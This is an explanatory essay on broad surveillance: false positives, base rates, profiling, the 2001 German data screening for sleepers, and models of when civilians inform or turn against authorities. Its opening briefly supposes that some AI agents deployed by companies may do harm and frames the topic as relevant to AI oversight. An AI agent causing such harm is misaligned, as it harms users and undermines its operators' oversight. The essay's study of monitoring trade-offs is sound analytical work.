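# Broad surveillance and civilian cooperation: false positives, backlash and what carries over to AI oversight

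## What broad monitoring is and why authorities turn to it

Broad monitoring means watching, stopping or searching a whole population or group without prior suspicion of any individual in it. Authorities usually turn to it when they believe a few dangerous people live among many harmless ones and they cannot tell the two apart. A garrison in an occupied town is in this position, as is a police force after a terrorist attack. Companies that run AI systems face a similar problem, because a few of their users or AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) may do harm while the rest do none.

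German police faced the problem in the autumn of 2001. Some of the 9/11 attackers had lived in Germany, and the police feared that it still had "sleepers", people who live quietly and lawfully until the day they carry out an attack, but they had no names. With a local court's permission, police in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia obtained about 5.2 million records on men born between 1960 and 1983 from universities, residents' registration offices and the national register of foreigners. A computer compared the records with a profile: male, 18 to 40, a student or former student, Muslim, and from one of a list of mostly Muslim countries. It found 11,004 matches, roughly one record in 475. Other states did the same, and the Federal Criminal Police Office put some 32,000 matches into a national file, which it compared with further lists, such as one of people with pilot's licences. The Federal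 Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* gives these figures and records that, more than four years on, the operation had not identified any sleepers.

Soldiers know the same difficulty from wars without front lines. Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, gives it the name used here, the identification problem: fighters and spies hide among civilians, and the authority cannot pick them out. He quotes an American officer on patrol in an Afghan village: "Two out of 10 people here hate you and want to kill you." An Indian officer in Kashmir told a journalist that very few militants were left. Asked why the government then kept half a million men there, he answered, "you don't know who they are." The cost of not knowing shows up in patrol counts from Vietnam. In one month of 1964 government forces there ran 59,996 minor operations and made contact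 with the Vietcong 451 times, and the CIA later estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly 2 million small-unit operations in 1966–68 met any insurgents. (A patrol is a cruder thing than a search of people or records, and insurgents who saw one coming could step aside, so these figures do not measure how many insurgents there were.)

Broad monitoring is the opposite of targeted monitoring, which means watching a named person or account because of prior evidence about it. For example, police might tap a man's phone because they found his fingerprints on a bomb part. According to *Mass surveillance* (Kersley, 2015), a briefing for the campaign group Remote Control Project, the whole difference is that mass surveillance does not depend on prior suspicion. In practice, the two can be hard to separate. *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (National Research Council, 2015), a report by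 a committee of American scientists and engineers, pointed out that the US government's definition counted a search on the word "Syria" as targeted, although it would cover vast numbers of people of no interest. The committee preferred to ask whether a significant portion of the collected data concerned people who were not current targets, but it conceded that "significant" does not set a precise threshold.

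An invented town can illustrate a few more terms. It has 10,000 residents, and ten of them plan attacks on the garrison. The base rate, the share of the watched population that is hostile, is therefore 0.1 percent. The garrison searches every house and flags anyone who owns a certain kind of wire. Eight of the ten attackers own some, so the search's sensitivity, the share of all hostile people whom it flags, is 80 percent. But 100 of the 9,990 harmless residents also own some, mostly electricians and people who mend radios. Each of them is a false positive, and the false positive rate, the share of all harmless people whom the search flags, is about 1 percent. The search flags 108 people in total, eight of them attackers, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are hostile, is about 7 percent.

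People easily confuse the false positive rate with precision, and the confusion does real damage. This search wrongly flags only one in a hundred harmless residents, yet more than nine in ten of the people it flags are harmless, because the base rate is low. Bayes' rule is the formula that relates precision to the base rate.

Nobody could have known most of these numbers in the German case. Judging by what investigators found, precision was zero. Sensitivity will stay unknown because nobody knows whether there were any sleepers to find.

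### Collecting, flagging and acting

People who argue about surveillance often treat three steps as one. An authority collects data on everyone, flags some of them, and acts on the flags. In North Rhine-Westphalia the police collected 5.2 million records and flagged 11,004. The authorities had deleted the unmatched records by 10 December 2001. Justice Evelyn Haas, who dissented from part of the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling, said the police singled out fewer than a hundred people for individual checks. The number of people affected could be put in the millions, the thousands or the dozens, depending on which step is counted.

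An authority can collect data broadly and still limit how it uses them. From 2006 the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, stored bulk records of domestic telephone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. Its analysts could query the records only if they could explain why they reasonably suspected the target of belonging to a foreign terrorist organisation. The National Research Council's committee noted that, with queries this restricted, analysts often examine very little of what the agency holds. The committee also described how software could enforce such limits. Analysts would reach the data only through a guard program, which would check each query against the rules and record it in a log that nobody could alter. Outsiders would be able to inspect the program and the rules without seeing any secret data. At the time,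 they largely had to take the agency's word that its staff applied the controls.

People disagree about whether storing a record about someone harms them if nobody reads it. The British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee argued that bulk collection was not mass surveillance, because human analysts saw only a tiny fraction of the data. Campaigners reply that the intrusion begins at collection. Eric Metcalfe of the legal group JUSTICE, whom Kersley quotes, compared it to putting a camera in every bedroom and promising not to switch it on without a judge's authorisation. The German judges took a position between these two. They found that the measure interfered with the rights of the roughly 11,000 people whose records matched, but they did not count data that a computer records incidentally and deletes at once without a trace. They also held that the number of people whose data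 the police had gathered mattered in deciding whether the measure was proportionate.

The three steps matter for public cooperation as well as for law. A man whom the police question at work has reason to resent it, as do the colleagues who watch, but he cannot resent a computer's comparison of his enrolment record with a profile if he never learns of it. However, authorities cannot rely on the early steps staying secret. The order in North Rhine-Westphalia became public, and the majority of the court thought that a known search for Muslim students risked stigmatising Muslims generally, including those it had not flagged.

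### Monitoring and informing

An authority can learn who is hostile in two main ways, through its own monitoring or from someone who knows. Telling the authority is called informing, and it includes a tip about a neighbour, a victim's report of a crime and a witness's testimony in court. Magruder's *Explaining insurgent identification* adds a third way, in which militants sometimes identify themselves by doing something they know will reveal which side they are on.

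Many researchers who study insurgencies think informing is the stronger route. *The Empiricists' Insurgency* (Berman and Matanock, 2015), a review of research on recent wars, begins with a village in Afghanistan or the Philippines where rebels ambush patrols and plant roadside bombs. The government has more soldiers and better equipment, but these are of little use while the rebels can vanish into the population after each attack. Residents are likely to see the preparations, and with one anonymous call a resident can tell the soldiers where to go and whom to look for. Kalyvas describes betrayal as an obsession in insurgent movements, and he cites an estimate that between 1942 and 1944 the French resistance lost more people to betrayal from within its own ranks than to German action.

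Informing is also unreliable. Sometimes residents do not know who is hostile, especially when the hostile people are spies or clandestine agents. According to Kalyvas, residents much more often know but keep quiet, for reasons that include sympathy and fear.

In practice, authorities pursue both routes at once. Austin Long's *On "Other War"* (2006), which summarizes five decades of counterinsurgency research at RAND, an American research institute, recommends gathering data on everybody through a census and national identity cards. The same list of recommendations includes amnesties and rewards for insurgents who surrender or provide intelligence, with no mention that one approach might interfere with the other.

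The central question here is whether more monitoring reduces informing, and there are plausible arguments both ways. House searches, checkpoints and false accusations fall mostly on harmless people, the same people the authority needs information from. Someone whose brother spent a week in a cell for owning wire may decide not to report what he knows. Theories of informing develop this argument in detail. On the other hand, a resident who has kept quiet because the insurgents would kill him may start to talk once patrols make his street safe.

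The answer also affects the value of monitoring itself, because a lot of collected data is useful only once authorities get a name from another source. The National Research Council's committee looked at three uses of bulk communications data: tracing the contacts of a known target, keeping track of a target who changes phone numbers, and sorting a list of suspicious numbers by urgency. All three start with a person or phone number already under suspicion. If some of these leads come from informants, an authority that loses its informants will also get less use out of the data it has collected.

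Much of the best research on whether harming civilians reduces the information they share comes from wars, where the harm is mostly death and injury from shelling, bombing and gunfire. In Berman and Matanock's framework, civilian casualties turn residents against the side responsible. Losing a child to an artillery shell is very different from having a student record compared with a list. Findings from wars are therefore relevant to monitoring that leads to harm, such as when a flag prompts soldiers to raid a home at night, but they support few conclusions about a database search that nobody notices.

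### The case for watching everyone

The simplest argument for broad monitoring is that it can identify suspects without a prior lead, as it did at least once in Germany. In the 1970s, police were hunting the Red Army Faction, a far-left group that carried out bombings and killings. They had worked out that its members rented flats under false names and paid their bills in cash. According to Kett-Straub (2006), *Data Screening of Muslim Sleepers Unconstitutional*, electricity companies gave police lists of customers who paid in cash, and police removed everyone who appeared under the same name in residents' registers, pension records and similar sources. The remaining customers did not officially exist, and officers went to look at their flats. They found one that the group was using and arrested one member. Kett-Straub counts this as the method's only relevant success. It shows that, to succeed,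 screening needs a feature that hostile people have and almost nobody else does.

Bulk collection also lets investigators look into the past. When they first identify someone as a terrorist, they want to know whom he was in touch with last year, and they can find out only if someone kept the records. The National Research Council's committee was asked to look for software that could replace bulk collection, and it concluded that none could for this purpose. It declined to judge whether the benefit was worth the loss of privacy.

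Broad monitoring may also catch people whom nobody would report. The 9/11 attackers had lived in Hamburg for years without raising suspicion, as the German broadcaster DW noted, so even the best relations between police and public would not have produced a tip about them. This seems to be the best reason for not relying on informants alone. But a sleeper goes unnoticed because he behaves like everyone else, which also makes him hard to profile. The German profile fell back on age, sex, religion and origin, which fitted thousands of harmless students.

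Broad monitoring can also deter attacks. Someone who expects a search at the station may leave the bomb at home. A search that works this way will find nothing, so an empty record is weaker evidence of failure than it appears, though it isn't evidence of success either. But hostile people can adapt without giving up. The Mau Mau rebels in colonial Kenya at first marked their initiates with seven cuts, and Kalyvas cites a recollection that they soon stopped because the cuts made them too easy for the police to recognise.

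Defenders add that broad monitoring treats people alike. If guards search every bag, no guard gets to decide who looks suspicious. Haas made a related point in her dissent, writing that each person is in effect anonymous among millions of records, and that the burden on any one of them is no heavier because the police also looked at others. These arguments work better for collecting data than for flagging people. For example, the police in North Rhine-Westphalia gathered data on men of a certain age whatever their faith, and then picked out the Muslims.

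Haas also argued that the greater the possible damage, the less probable it needs to be before the police may act. All eight judges accepted that screening could be lawful, and the majority did not think it unsuitable merely because it yields useful intelligence in comparatively few cases. But six held that a general threat of terrorism did not justify it and that the police needed facts pointing to a specific danger. Kett-Straub was more critical of its usefulness and thought that sorting so much insignificant data might even have made the country less safe by tying up staff the police needed elsewhere.

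The judges also disagreed about how screening affects the people screened. The majority feared that people who felt watched would no longer act without worry. Haas replied that a data comparison lasting seconds would not inhibit anyone or change their behaviour. Both are claims about behaviour that researchers can test.

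## The arithmetic of searching many people for a few offenders

The garrison's search for wire flagged mostly harmless people because so few residents were hostile. Bayes' rule gives the general relation. Write b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. Hostile people whom the test flags make up a share b × s of everyone searched, and harmless people whom it flags make up a share (1 − b) × f. Precision is the hostile share divided by the sum of the two:

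precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a city of 1,000,000 people has 100 hostile people in it, and a test has a sensitivity of 99 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. The test flags 99 of the hostile people and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless people. Its precision is 99 out of 10,098, or just under 1 percent.

Concluding from such a test that a flagged person is 99 percent likely to be hostile is a mistake statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy. In this city the true figure is about 1 percent. A more sensitive test would hardly help, because this one misses only one hostile person. Lowering the false positive rate would help far more. For half the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 10,000. For nine in ten to be right, the limit is about one in 91,000.

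### A second test

The authority can test the 10,098 flagged people again. If the second test is as good as the first and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags only 1 percent of the 9,999 harmless people among them.

| Stage | Hostile people remaining | Harmless people remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After one test | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
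| After two independent tests | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| After three independent tests | 97 | 1 | 99% |

The same step is easier to follow in odds. New evidence multiplies the odds that someone is hostile by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is to appear for a hostile person than for a harmless one. Before any test, the odds are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. The first test has a likelihood ratio of 99 (99 percent divided by 1 percent), which raises the odds to 1 to 101.

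Suppose a resident then phones in a tip about one of the flagged people, and tips are 100 times as likely to concern a given hostile person as a given harmless one. The odds become 100 to 101, almost even, whether the tip or the test comes first. A tip alone, about someone the test had never examined, would give odds of about 1 to 100, so a tip of this quality is about as informative as the test, and neither is much use alone. If residents also use the tip line to pursue grudges, so that tips are only five times as likely to concern a hostile person, the test and tip together give odds of 5 to 101, a precision of under 5 percent.

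Multiplying the odds this way requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, meaning that the second must distinguish offenders from other people as well among those already flagged as it does in general. Suppose the resident calls because he saw officers outside his neighbour's flat, and the officers had come because of the flag. His call then adds no information, and the odds are still 1 to 101.

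Two tests can also produce false positives for the same reason. In the garrison town, a second search for soldering irons would flag the electricians again, because they own soldering irons for the same innocent reason they own wire. In the city, suppose the second test wrongly flags one in ten of the 9,999 harmless people flagged by the first, rather than one in a hundred. Precision after two tests is then 9 percent instead of 49. If the second test wrongly flags half of them, precision is 2 percent. The second test's maker could still truthfully report a false positive rate of 1 percent, because that could be the rate across the whole population.

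This gives the authority a reason to want evidence from a different kind of source. A second database often reflects the same habits as the first, but a neighbour who has seen what a man keeps in his garage has different information.

### Many weak indicators

An authority may combine many poor tests instead of a few good ones. It stores people's locations, payments and calls, compares them with lists of suspicious ones, and flags anyone with enough matches. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) calculates how often such a rule would flag harmless people.

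In his main example, a system tracks 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. A harmless person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching each indicator, so the average harmless person matches five by chance. The number of matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare independent events. About 0.0226 percent of harmless people therefore reach 15, which makes 226 false alerts in a city of a million. If the system required 15 particular indicators, the chance of matching them all would be about 3 in 10^35, low enough to rule out false alerts in any population on Earth. False alerts are far more common because the system accepts any 15, and there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose 15 of the 1,000.

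Pollanen calls a system unreliable once it is likely to flag at least one harmless person, and by that standard this one is certain to fail. The standard is a strange one for a police force, because police expect to clear some of their suspects. The system has much better precision than the single test above. If it also flagged 99 of 100 hostile people in the city, about 30 percent of its flags would be right. With only one hostile person in the city, under half a percent would be. Pollanen also derives the condition for useful precision. He mostly takes sensitivity as given, though he sketches a simple model in which it falls once the threshold exceeds the number of indicators a hostile person would be expected to match. He does not estimate that number, which depends on the application, so we can't tell from his analysis how good such a system would be.

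False alerts rise in proportion to the number of people watched. Ten cities of this size would produce 2,260 false alerts. If hostile people are equally common in all ten, precision stays the same. If the authority is still looking for only the same 100 people, precision drops to about 4 percent.

If the threshold stays the same, adding data increases false matches more than adding people does. With 2,000 indicators, the average harmless person matches ten, and about 83,000 people in a million match at least 15. Pollanen gives the example of a border system that starts with 100 indicators, each with a 1 percent chance of an innocent match, and flags anyone with at least five matches. If its data grow by 50 percent a year, the average harmless traveller reaches the threshold in about four years. Raising the threshold to ten would delay that by less than two years.

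One way to limit false alerts is to keep raising the threshold. Pollanen argues that if data grows exponentially, the threshold would have to as well, until it was too high to detect anything useful. His own formula gives some reason to doubt this. With 2,000 indicators and a threshold of 30, the expected number of false alerts in a city of a million falls from 226 to about 0.25. If the new indicators are as informative as the old ones, hostile people will also match about twice as many, so the bigger system is better.

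The better argument against collecting more data is that new indicators often repeat old ones. A man who works near one flagged street corner also walks past the next one. Pollanen estimates that 10,000 location cells covering 100 square kilometres are worth only about 64 independent ones if people's presence in nearby cells is correlated over distances of about 500 metres. He also estimates that a year of daily locations might be worth six independent observations. He describes both estimates as heuristic, but one harmless habit can set off dozens of indicators, just as it can make a second test repeat the first test's error.

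A threshold also magnifies differences between groups. Pollanen imagines two neighbourhoods of 100,000 people. The police watch one more closely, so its residents are four times as likely to match any given indicator by chance. With 100 indicators and a threshold of three, the less watched neighbourhood produces about 1,400 false alerts and the other about 32,300, or 23 times as many. The gap is this large because a typical resident of the more watched neighbourhood is already close to the threshold, while most people in the other are far below it.

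He had no operational data to test this against, since such data are usually secret or proprietary. Instead, he built a toy system from census records on 30,162 people, using 15 indicators such as overtime work, capital gains and foreign birth, and treated everyone as harmless. At middle thresholds, false alerts were up to 1.6 times as common as the Poisson formula predicted, which he attributes to overlap between the indicators. Asian and Pacific Islander men matched 2.5 times as many indicators on average as Black women. The system flagged these men at four times the women's rate at a threshold of three, and at 107 times the women's rate at a threshold of seven. The trend is convincing, but the last figure is very uncertain because the published rates imply that only one of the 1,399 women was flagged at that threshold.

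Without a correction, false alerts fall mainly on the people an authority already watches most. The authority could even them out by requiring more matches before it flags someone from the more heavily watched group. Pollanen objects that this only builds the unequal exposure into the threshold for an alert, and he would rather equalise how much data the authority collects on each group.

### Choosing whom to check

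An authority with the resources to check only a few people closely has to choose whom to check. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) showed that, under certain assumptions, checking people in proportion to how suspicious they are works no better than picking them at random.

William Press, a computer scientist and computational biologist, assumed that there is exactly one offender and that the authority knows each person's true probability of being the offender. In his model, people pass through checkpoints repeatedly, and checking the offender always identifies him. The most important assumption is that the checkpoints keep no record of whom they have already cleared.

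Let p be the probability that a given person is the offender, and q the share of checks that fall on that person. If he is the offender, the authority needs 1/q checks on average to reach him, so the expected length of the search is the sum of p/q over everyone. If the authority checks a population of N people at random, q is 1/N for each person and the sum is N. If it checks people in proportion to suspicion, q equals p, so every term is 1 and the sum is again N.

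For example, suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 are each 16 times as likely to be the offender as each of the other 900. There is then a 64 percent chance that the offender is one of the 100. If those 100 also get 64 percent of the checks, the authority needs 156 checks on average to find an offender among them. If the offender is one of the other 900, it needs 2,500 on average, because most of its checks are repeat stops of the same 100 people. The overall average is 1,000, the same as with random checks.

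The best policy lies in between, with each person's share of the checks (q) proportional to the square root of the probability that they are the offender (p). Giving a person slightly more of the checks shortens the expected search in proportion to p/q², so moving checks towards people with a higher p/q² helps until the value is equal for everyone. Under this rule, someone 16 times as likely to be the offender gets four times as many checks, and the average search in the example falls from 1,000 checks to 676. According to *Researcher proposes statistical method to enhance airport secondary security screenings* (2009), an announcement from the University of Texas at Austin, Press found the rule while looking for a way to sample long sequences of DNA.

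An authority that remembers whom it has cleared can do much better than this. If it checks the 100 suspicious people first and never checks anyone twice, it needs about 231 checks on average. Even a random search without repeats needs about 500, fewer than the square-root rule needs without memory. *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) compares 16 versions of the problem and proves that avoiding repeats shortens the search when checks always recognise the offender. In one of its examples, police are looking for a robber's red getaway car, and units would have to tell each other which cars they had already stopped to avoid repeats.

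Press's result therefore applies better to airport queues than to searches of stored records, where software can easily keep a list of the people already checked. That list can become outdated, however, because someone the authority clears this year may turn hostile next year.

In *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, a reply to a later version of Press's argument, the statistician Meng (2012) rejected the goal itself. A suicide bomber passes through security with his bomb once, so the relevant measure is the chance that he gets through that time, not the number of checks needed to find him eventually. Meng also found that the formula in that version could give probabilities above 1. He compared the methods using 880 passengers with known probabilities of being the attacker and enough staff to check 220 of them. The attacker got through 75 percent of the time with random checks, 33.75 percent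 with the square-root rule, and 15 percent when staff checked the 220 most suspicious passengers.

Meng also found that if the authority gets many chances, the policy that best prevents escape approaches uniform checks, so concentrated checks suit cases where it gets only one. An organised opponent can also exploit concentrated checks. In Meng's example, 660 passengers face no check, and a group that works out the profile can send one of them.

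Ordinary policing is often closer to Meng's problem than to Press's. Officers who frisk people for weapons are looking for many carriers, not one, and each frisk either finds a weapon or doesn't. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* reports that officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40 percent of the time. If they had frisked only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon, they could have recovered almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks, sparing many harmless people.

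That requires good estimates of individual risk, which are much harder to get for terrorists than for people carrying weapons. Press told Scientific American's *Face Value* that he personally thought the limited profiling his rule describes was not worth the social harm.

### What a wrong flag may cost

A screening scheme with a precision of 1 percent can still be useful, depending on what happens to the 99 percent of flagged people who are false positives. Medical screening for a rare disease flags mostly healthy people, and this can be sensible if a second blood test settles the matter in a few days, since a healthy patient then suffers only about a week of worry.

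Let B be the benefit of following up a hostile person and H the total loss from following up a harmless one, including staff time and the harm done. The scheme does more harm than good when H times the number of harmless people flagged exceeds B times the number of hostile people flagged. In the city of a million, the test flags 101 harmless people for every hostile one, so the scheme does more harm than good if H is more than about a hundredth of B. This comparison leaves out the cost of testing the whole population, which counts further against the scheme.

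Staff time alone can decide whether such a search is worthwhile. If an officer can clear a flag in half an hour by reading a file, the 10,098 flags would take about three officers a year. If each flag needs a week of investigation, they would take more than 200 officers. The harm to the people flagged varies even more. Few of them would notice an officer spending half an hour on their file, but detaining each of them for a week would add up to about 190 years of wrongful detention.

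The same reasoning gives stricter limits for harsher measures. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to be convicted. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, an article on forensic evidence, treats this as a statement about how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one, and points out that the best threshold also depends on how many of the potential suspects are guilty. Taken literally, Blackstone's ratio requires a probability of guilt above ten in eleven to convict. In the city, a flagged person's probability of guilt would exceed that only after the third independent test.

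Some people reject this kind of trade altogether. The legal scholar E. K. Cheng, whom the article discusses, argues that courts should not only maximise total benefit but also keep innocent people's risk of conviction acceptably low. On that view, some values of H are unacceptable however large B is.

Some searches of a whole population have high precision. Pollanen puts the probability that a standard DNA profile matches an unrelated person at around one in a trillion, so a search of a million profiles should produce almost no false matches. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* discusses digital searches that can withhold information from the police until there is a very high probability that a particular person committed the crime, and argues that they are dangerous because they detect crime too well. People who object to broad monitoring only because of false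 positives would have no reason to object to such a search. But it needs a trace from a crime that has already happened, which an authority looking for sleepers does not have.

H should also include lost information, and even a small loss matters. The test in the city produces 9,999 wrong follow-ups and 99 correct ones. Suppose one wrong follow-up in a hundred silences someone, perhaps the person investigated or a relative, who would later have led the police to another hostile person. The scheme would then cause the authority to miss about 100 hostile people, roughly as many as it finds.

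## Models of when civilians inform and when repression backfires

Whether a wrongful search makes civilians less willing to inform depends on why they inform. David Galula, a French officer who had served in Algeria, gave an influential answer in *Counterinsurgency Warfare* (1964). He argued that soldiers have to learn about guerrillas from the population, but that residents will not talk until they feel safe, which requires breaking the guerrillas' power. He proposed bringing enough troops into one area to drive off the armed bands, then stationing some of the troops among the residents. The troops would also control people's movements to cut the guerrillas off from their supporters. Galula therefore saw no conflict between watching everyone and winning informants. Shaver and Shapiro (2017) place him among several writers on the wars of decolonisation who thought that governments had to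 protect civilians from insurgents to get their cooperation.

### Control and the reward for staying innocent

Residents may also have reason to fear the government's troops, and Kalyvas's theory of civil war accounts for the danger from both sides. He divides a war zone into five parts according to how much control each side has. Where the government has full control, informing is safe, but few rebels are left to report. Where it has most of the control but rebels slip in at night, residents have people to report and some confidence that the government will protect them. Where the two sides are evenly matched, neither can protect anyone, so residents keep quiet. Closer to the rebels' strongholds, anyone who informs does so for the rebels. Selective killing needs informers, so Kalyvas expects little of it in the most evenly contested villages. If he is right, a government that harasses residents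 risks losing tips mainly in places it already mostly controls.

He argues that indiscriminate force can remove the reward for staying innocent. Suppose the commander of the garrison town jails people only on good individual evidence. An attacker has a 30 percent chance of being jailed and a harmless resident has a 1 percent chance, so joining the attackers adds 29 percentage points to a resident's risk. If the commander instead jails 30 percent of the people from any street near an attack, joining adds nothing to that risk. Joining may then be safer than staying innocent if the rebels can hide people.

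This only works if residents know why the garrison jails people. A commander who arrests only attackers but never explains the arrests could provoke the same reaction as one who arrests at random. Residents must also be able to choose a side. If the rebels are too weak to shelter anyone, or the army has moved the whole town into a guarded camp, people may be furious and still obey. That is one reason to take seriously Yuri Zhukov's claim that repression above some threshold stops producing more rebellion.

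Informers also have their own motives. A man may denounce a rival in love or someone he owes money, and the authority often can't tell his tip from an honest one. In a village where everyone soon learns who informed, the victim's relatives may take revenge, which discourages false tips as well as honest ones. Anonymity removes this deterrent. An authority that acts on malicious tips harms innocent people, even if it never meant to use indiscriminate force.

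### A game with three players

*Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) models the relationship between residents, rebels and government as a formal game, adapted from a model of street gangs. The model applies to wars in which some residents know what the rebels are doing and the government can stop attacks it hears about. In 2006, a Shia sheik in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar described the first condition when he told his Sunni colleagues on the city council, "Some of you know who they are."

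The game has four stages:

1. Chance sets n, the community's dislike of government rule. Only the community knows its value, though the others know the range it falls in.
2. The government chooses how much to provide in services such as schools, water and justice (g) and how much effort to put into fighting the rebels (m). At the same time, the rebels choose how much violence to attempt against the government (v).
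3. The community sees these choices and decides how much information to share (i), from nothing (0) to everything (1).
4. Chance settles who controls the area. The probability that the government does is h(m) × i, where h(m) rises from 0 towards 1 as the government's effort grows.

Under government control, the community gains g from services and loses n from living under a government it dislikes, for a payoff of g − n. Under rebel control, it gets no services and loses v from the fighting, for a payoff of −v. It therefore shares everything it knows if n is less than g + v, and otherwise shares nothing.

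As an invented example, let n be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, with g at 2 and v at 3. The community informs if n is below 5, which has a 50 percent chance. If h(m) is 0.6, the government has a 30 percent chance of control. Raising services (g) from 2 to 4 lifts the chance of informing to 70 percent and the chance of control to 42 percent. More soldiers would raise h(m), but they achieve nothing if the community keeps quiet, because h(m) is then multiplied by zero. Rebels also have to limit their violence, since it gives residents a reason to inform. The more services the government provides, the less violence it is in the rebels' interest to attempt.

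In an extension of the game, civilian casualties caused by the government make residents less likely to inform, just as a greater dislike of its rule would. If residents in the example expect government control to bring 3 units of harm, they inform only if n is below 2, which lowers the chance of informing from 50 to 20 percent.

However, the residents in this game only look ahead. They compare life under one side with life under the other, so anything they would experience either way cancels out. Berman and colleagues point out that services would no longer reduce violence if residents received all of them whoever was in control. The same reasoning applies to house searches, which discourage informing only if residents see them as part of life under the government. Residents who expect searches to continue whoever wins have no less reason to inform, and those who expect them to end once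 the rebels are gone have an extra reason to. If someone refuses to help because soldiers jailed his brother last year, the model can represent this only as a higher n, and it includes no account of how n would change.

The game also assumes that residents inform anonymously, so the rebels cannot punish them for it. This assumption is one of the main differences from Kalyvas's theory. Anonymity also gives the government a reason to provide public services instead of paying informers, because private payments can expose an informer. When Berman and colleagues let rebels retaliate, services still reduced violence, but the threat discouraged informing in the same way as dislike of the government. In the example, an expected loss of 5 units from reprisals would stop all informing unless the government offered more services or better protection.

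How much a government loses by alienating people also depends on how many of them know the same thing. The basic game treats the community as one person, but Berman and colleagues note that its results also hold for a community of different people as long as one informant is enough. Suppose ten residents know about a bomb factory and each independently has a 30 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 97 percent. If harsh treatment halves each resident's chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is still 80 percent. But if only the bomber's sister knows, the same treatment lowers the chance of a report from 30 percent to 15. A government that treats residents badly may therefore lose few tips about a large rebel band but many about someone working alone.

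Claver and Willmetts, who reviewed a later book by the same three researchers for the Dutch journal Militaire Spectator, objected that its version of the model has no flow of information from civilians to rebels. That matters for monitoring because a resident angry about a search could warn the rebels about the next one, not just keep quiet. They also complained that the book ignores successful brute force, and suggested the Russian wars in Chechnya as a test. Mass resettlement or killing can leave residents without the choice that the game models.

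### Crackdowns that extremists want

Extremists may want the government to harm civilians. In *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), Kydd and Walter argue that al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001 partly to provoke a military response that would mobilise Muslims around the world. Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson model this kind of provocation in *The Propaganda of the Deed* (2007). In their model, an extremist faction competes with a more moderate one for a population's support, and considers attacking the government in the hope that the response will drive people to the extremists.

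In Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson's model, a government's response to an attack can increase support for extremists by damaging the economy or by changing what people believe about the government's motives. Residents update these beliefs by Bayes' rule. As an invented example, suppose they think the government is equally likely to care about them or to be indifferent. They believe an indifferent government would answer an attack with a broad crackdown 80 percent of the time, and a caring one 20 percent of the time. After a crackdown, they put the chance that the government cares at 20 percent, compared with 80 percent if it holds back. Provocation is therefore a gamble for the extremists, because a government that shows restraint can end up with more support than it had before the attack. Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson likewise conclude that provocation can succeed but need not.

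The inference depends on what residents think a caring government would have done. If the police clearly had no suspects' names, residents might accept that even a caring government would have cracked down 60 percent of the time. A crackdown then lowers their belief that the government cares by only a little, from 50 percent to 43 percent. A government that could have arrested the culprits individually but searched the whole district anyway loses much more trust. Residents also have to know who carried out the crackdown and what prompted it. If they blame the extremists for provoking it, the provocation may help the moderates.

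*Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks* (Carter 2012) argues that groups sometimes choose tactics to provoke a forceful response and sometimes to avoid one. An attack therefore does not prove that the attackers wanted a crackdown.

The risk of backlash also depends on the type of measure. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), an overview of the research, separates defensive measures, which make attacks harder, from proactive ones, which confront terrorists directly. The main drawback of defensive measures is that terrorists switch to less protected targets, while proactive measures risk a backlash that brings terrorists more recruits. Broad monitoring can be either kind. Searching every bag at an airport is mostly defensive, but raiding every house in a district is proactive and much more likely to turn people against the government.

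### When wider powers lower security

Wider surveillance powers could make people less safe even if nobody resented the surveillance. *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?* (Dragu, 2011) models a contest between an antiterrorist agency and a terrorist organisation, leaving out any public reaction. In the model, weaker privacy protections do not necessarily reduce the probability of an attack, because both sides adjust to the change. The agency always wants less privacy, even when this makes an attack more likely.

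An invented example shows how both results can be true. Terrorists choose a level of activity, a, and the agency chooses what share of it to stop, e, so the probability of a successful attack is a × (1 − e). A successful attack raises the terrorists' payoff by 1 and lowers the agency's by 1. Activity lowers the terrorists' payoff by a²/2, and stopping it lowers the agency's by e²/8. Neither side can do better by changing only its own choice when a is 20 percent and e is 80 percent, so a successful attack has a 4 percent probability.

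Now the government weakens privacy protections. Terrorists have to work harder to stay hidden, which doubles their costs, and the agency's work becomes about 9 percent cheaper. The terrorists cut their activity to about 16 percent. But the smaller threat gives the agency less reason to work hard, so it cuts its effort to about 69 percent. The probability of a successful attack rises to 4.9 percent. The agency is still better off, because its combined losses from attacks and effort fall from 0.12 to 0.10.

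The result in this example depends on the agency being free to reduce its effort. If a law or a demanding minister had held that effort at 80 percent, the probability of an attack would have fallen to 2 percent. The result also requires the terrorists' costs to change much more than the agency's. With other numbers, weaker privacy protections would reduce attacks, so the example shows only that they need not. It does give a reason to discount an agency's request for more powers, because in Dragu's model the agency would ask for them whether or not they would reduce attacks.

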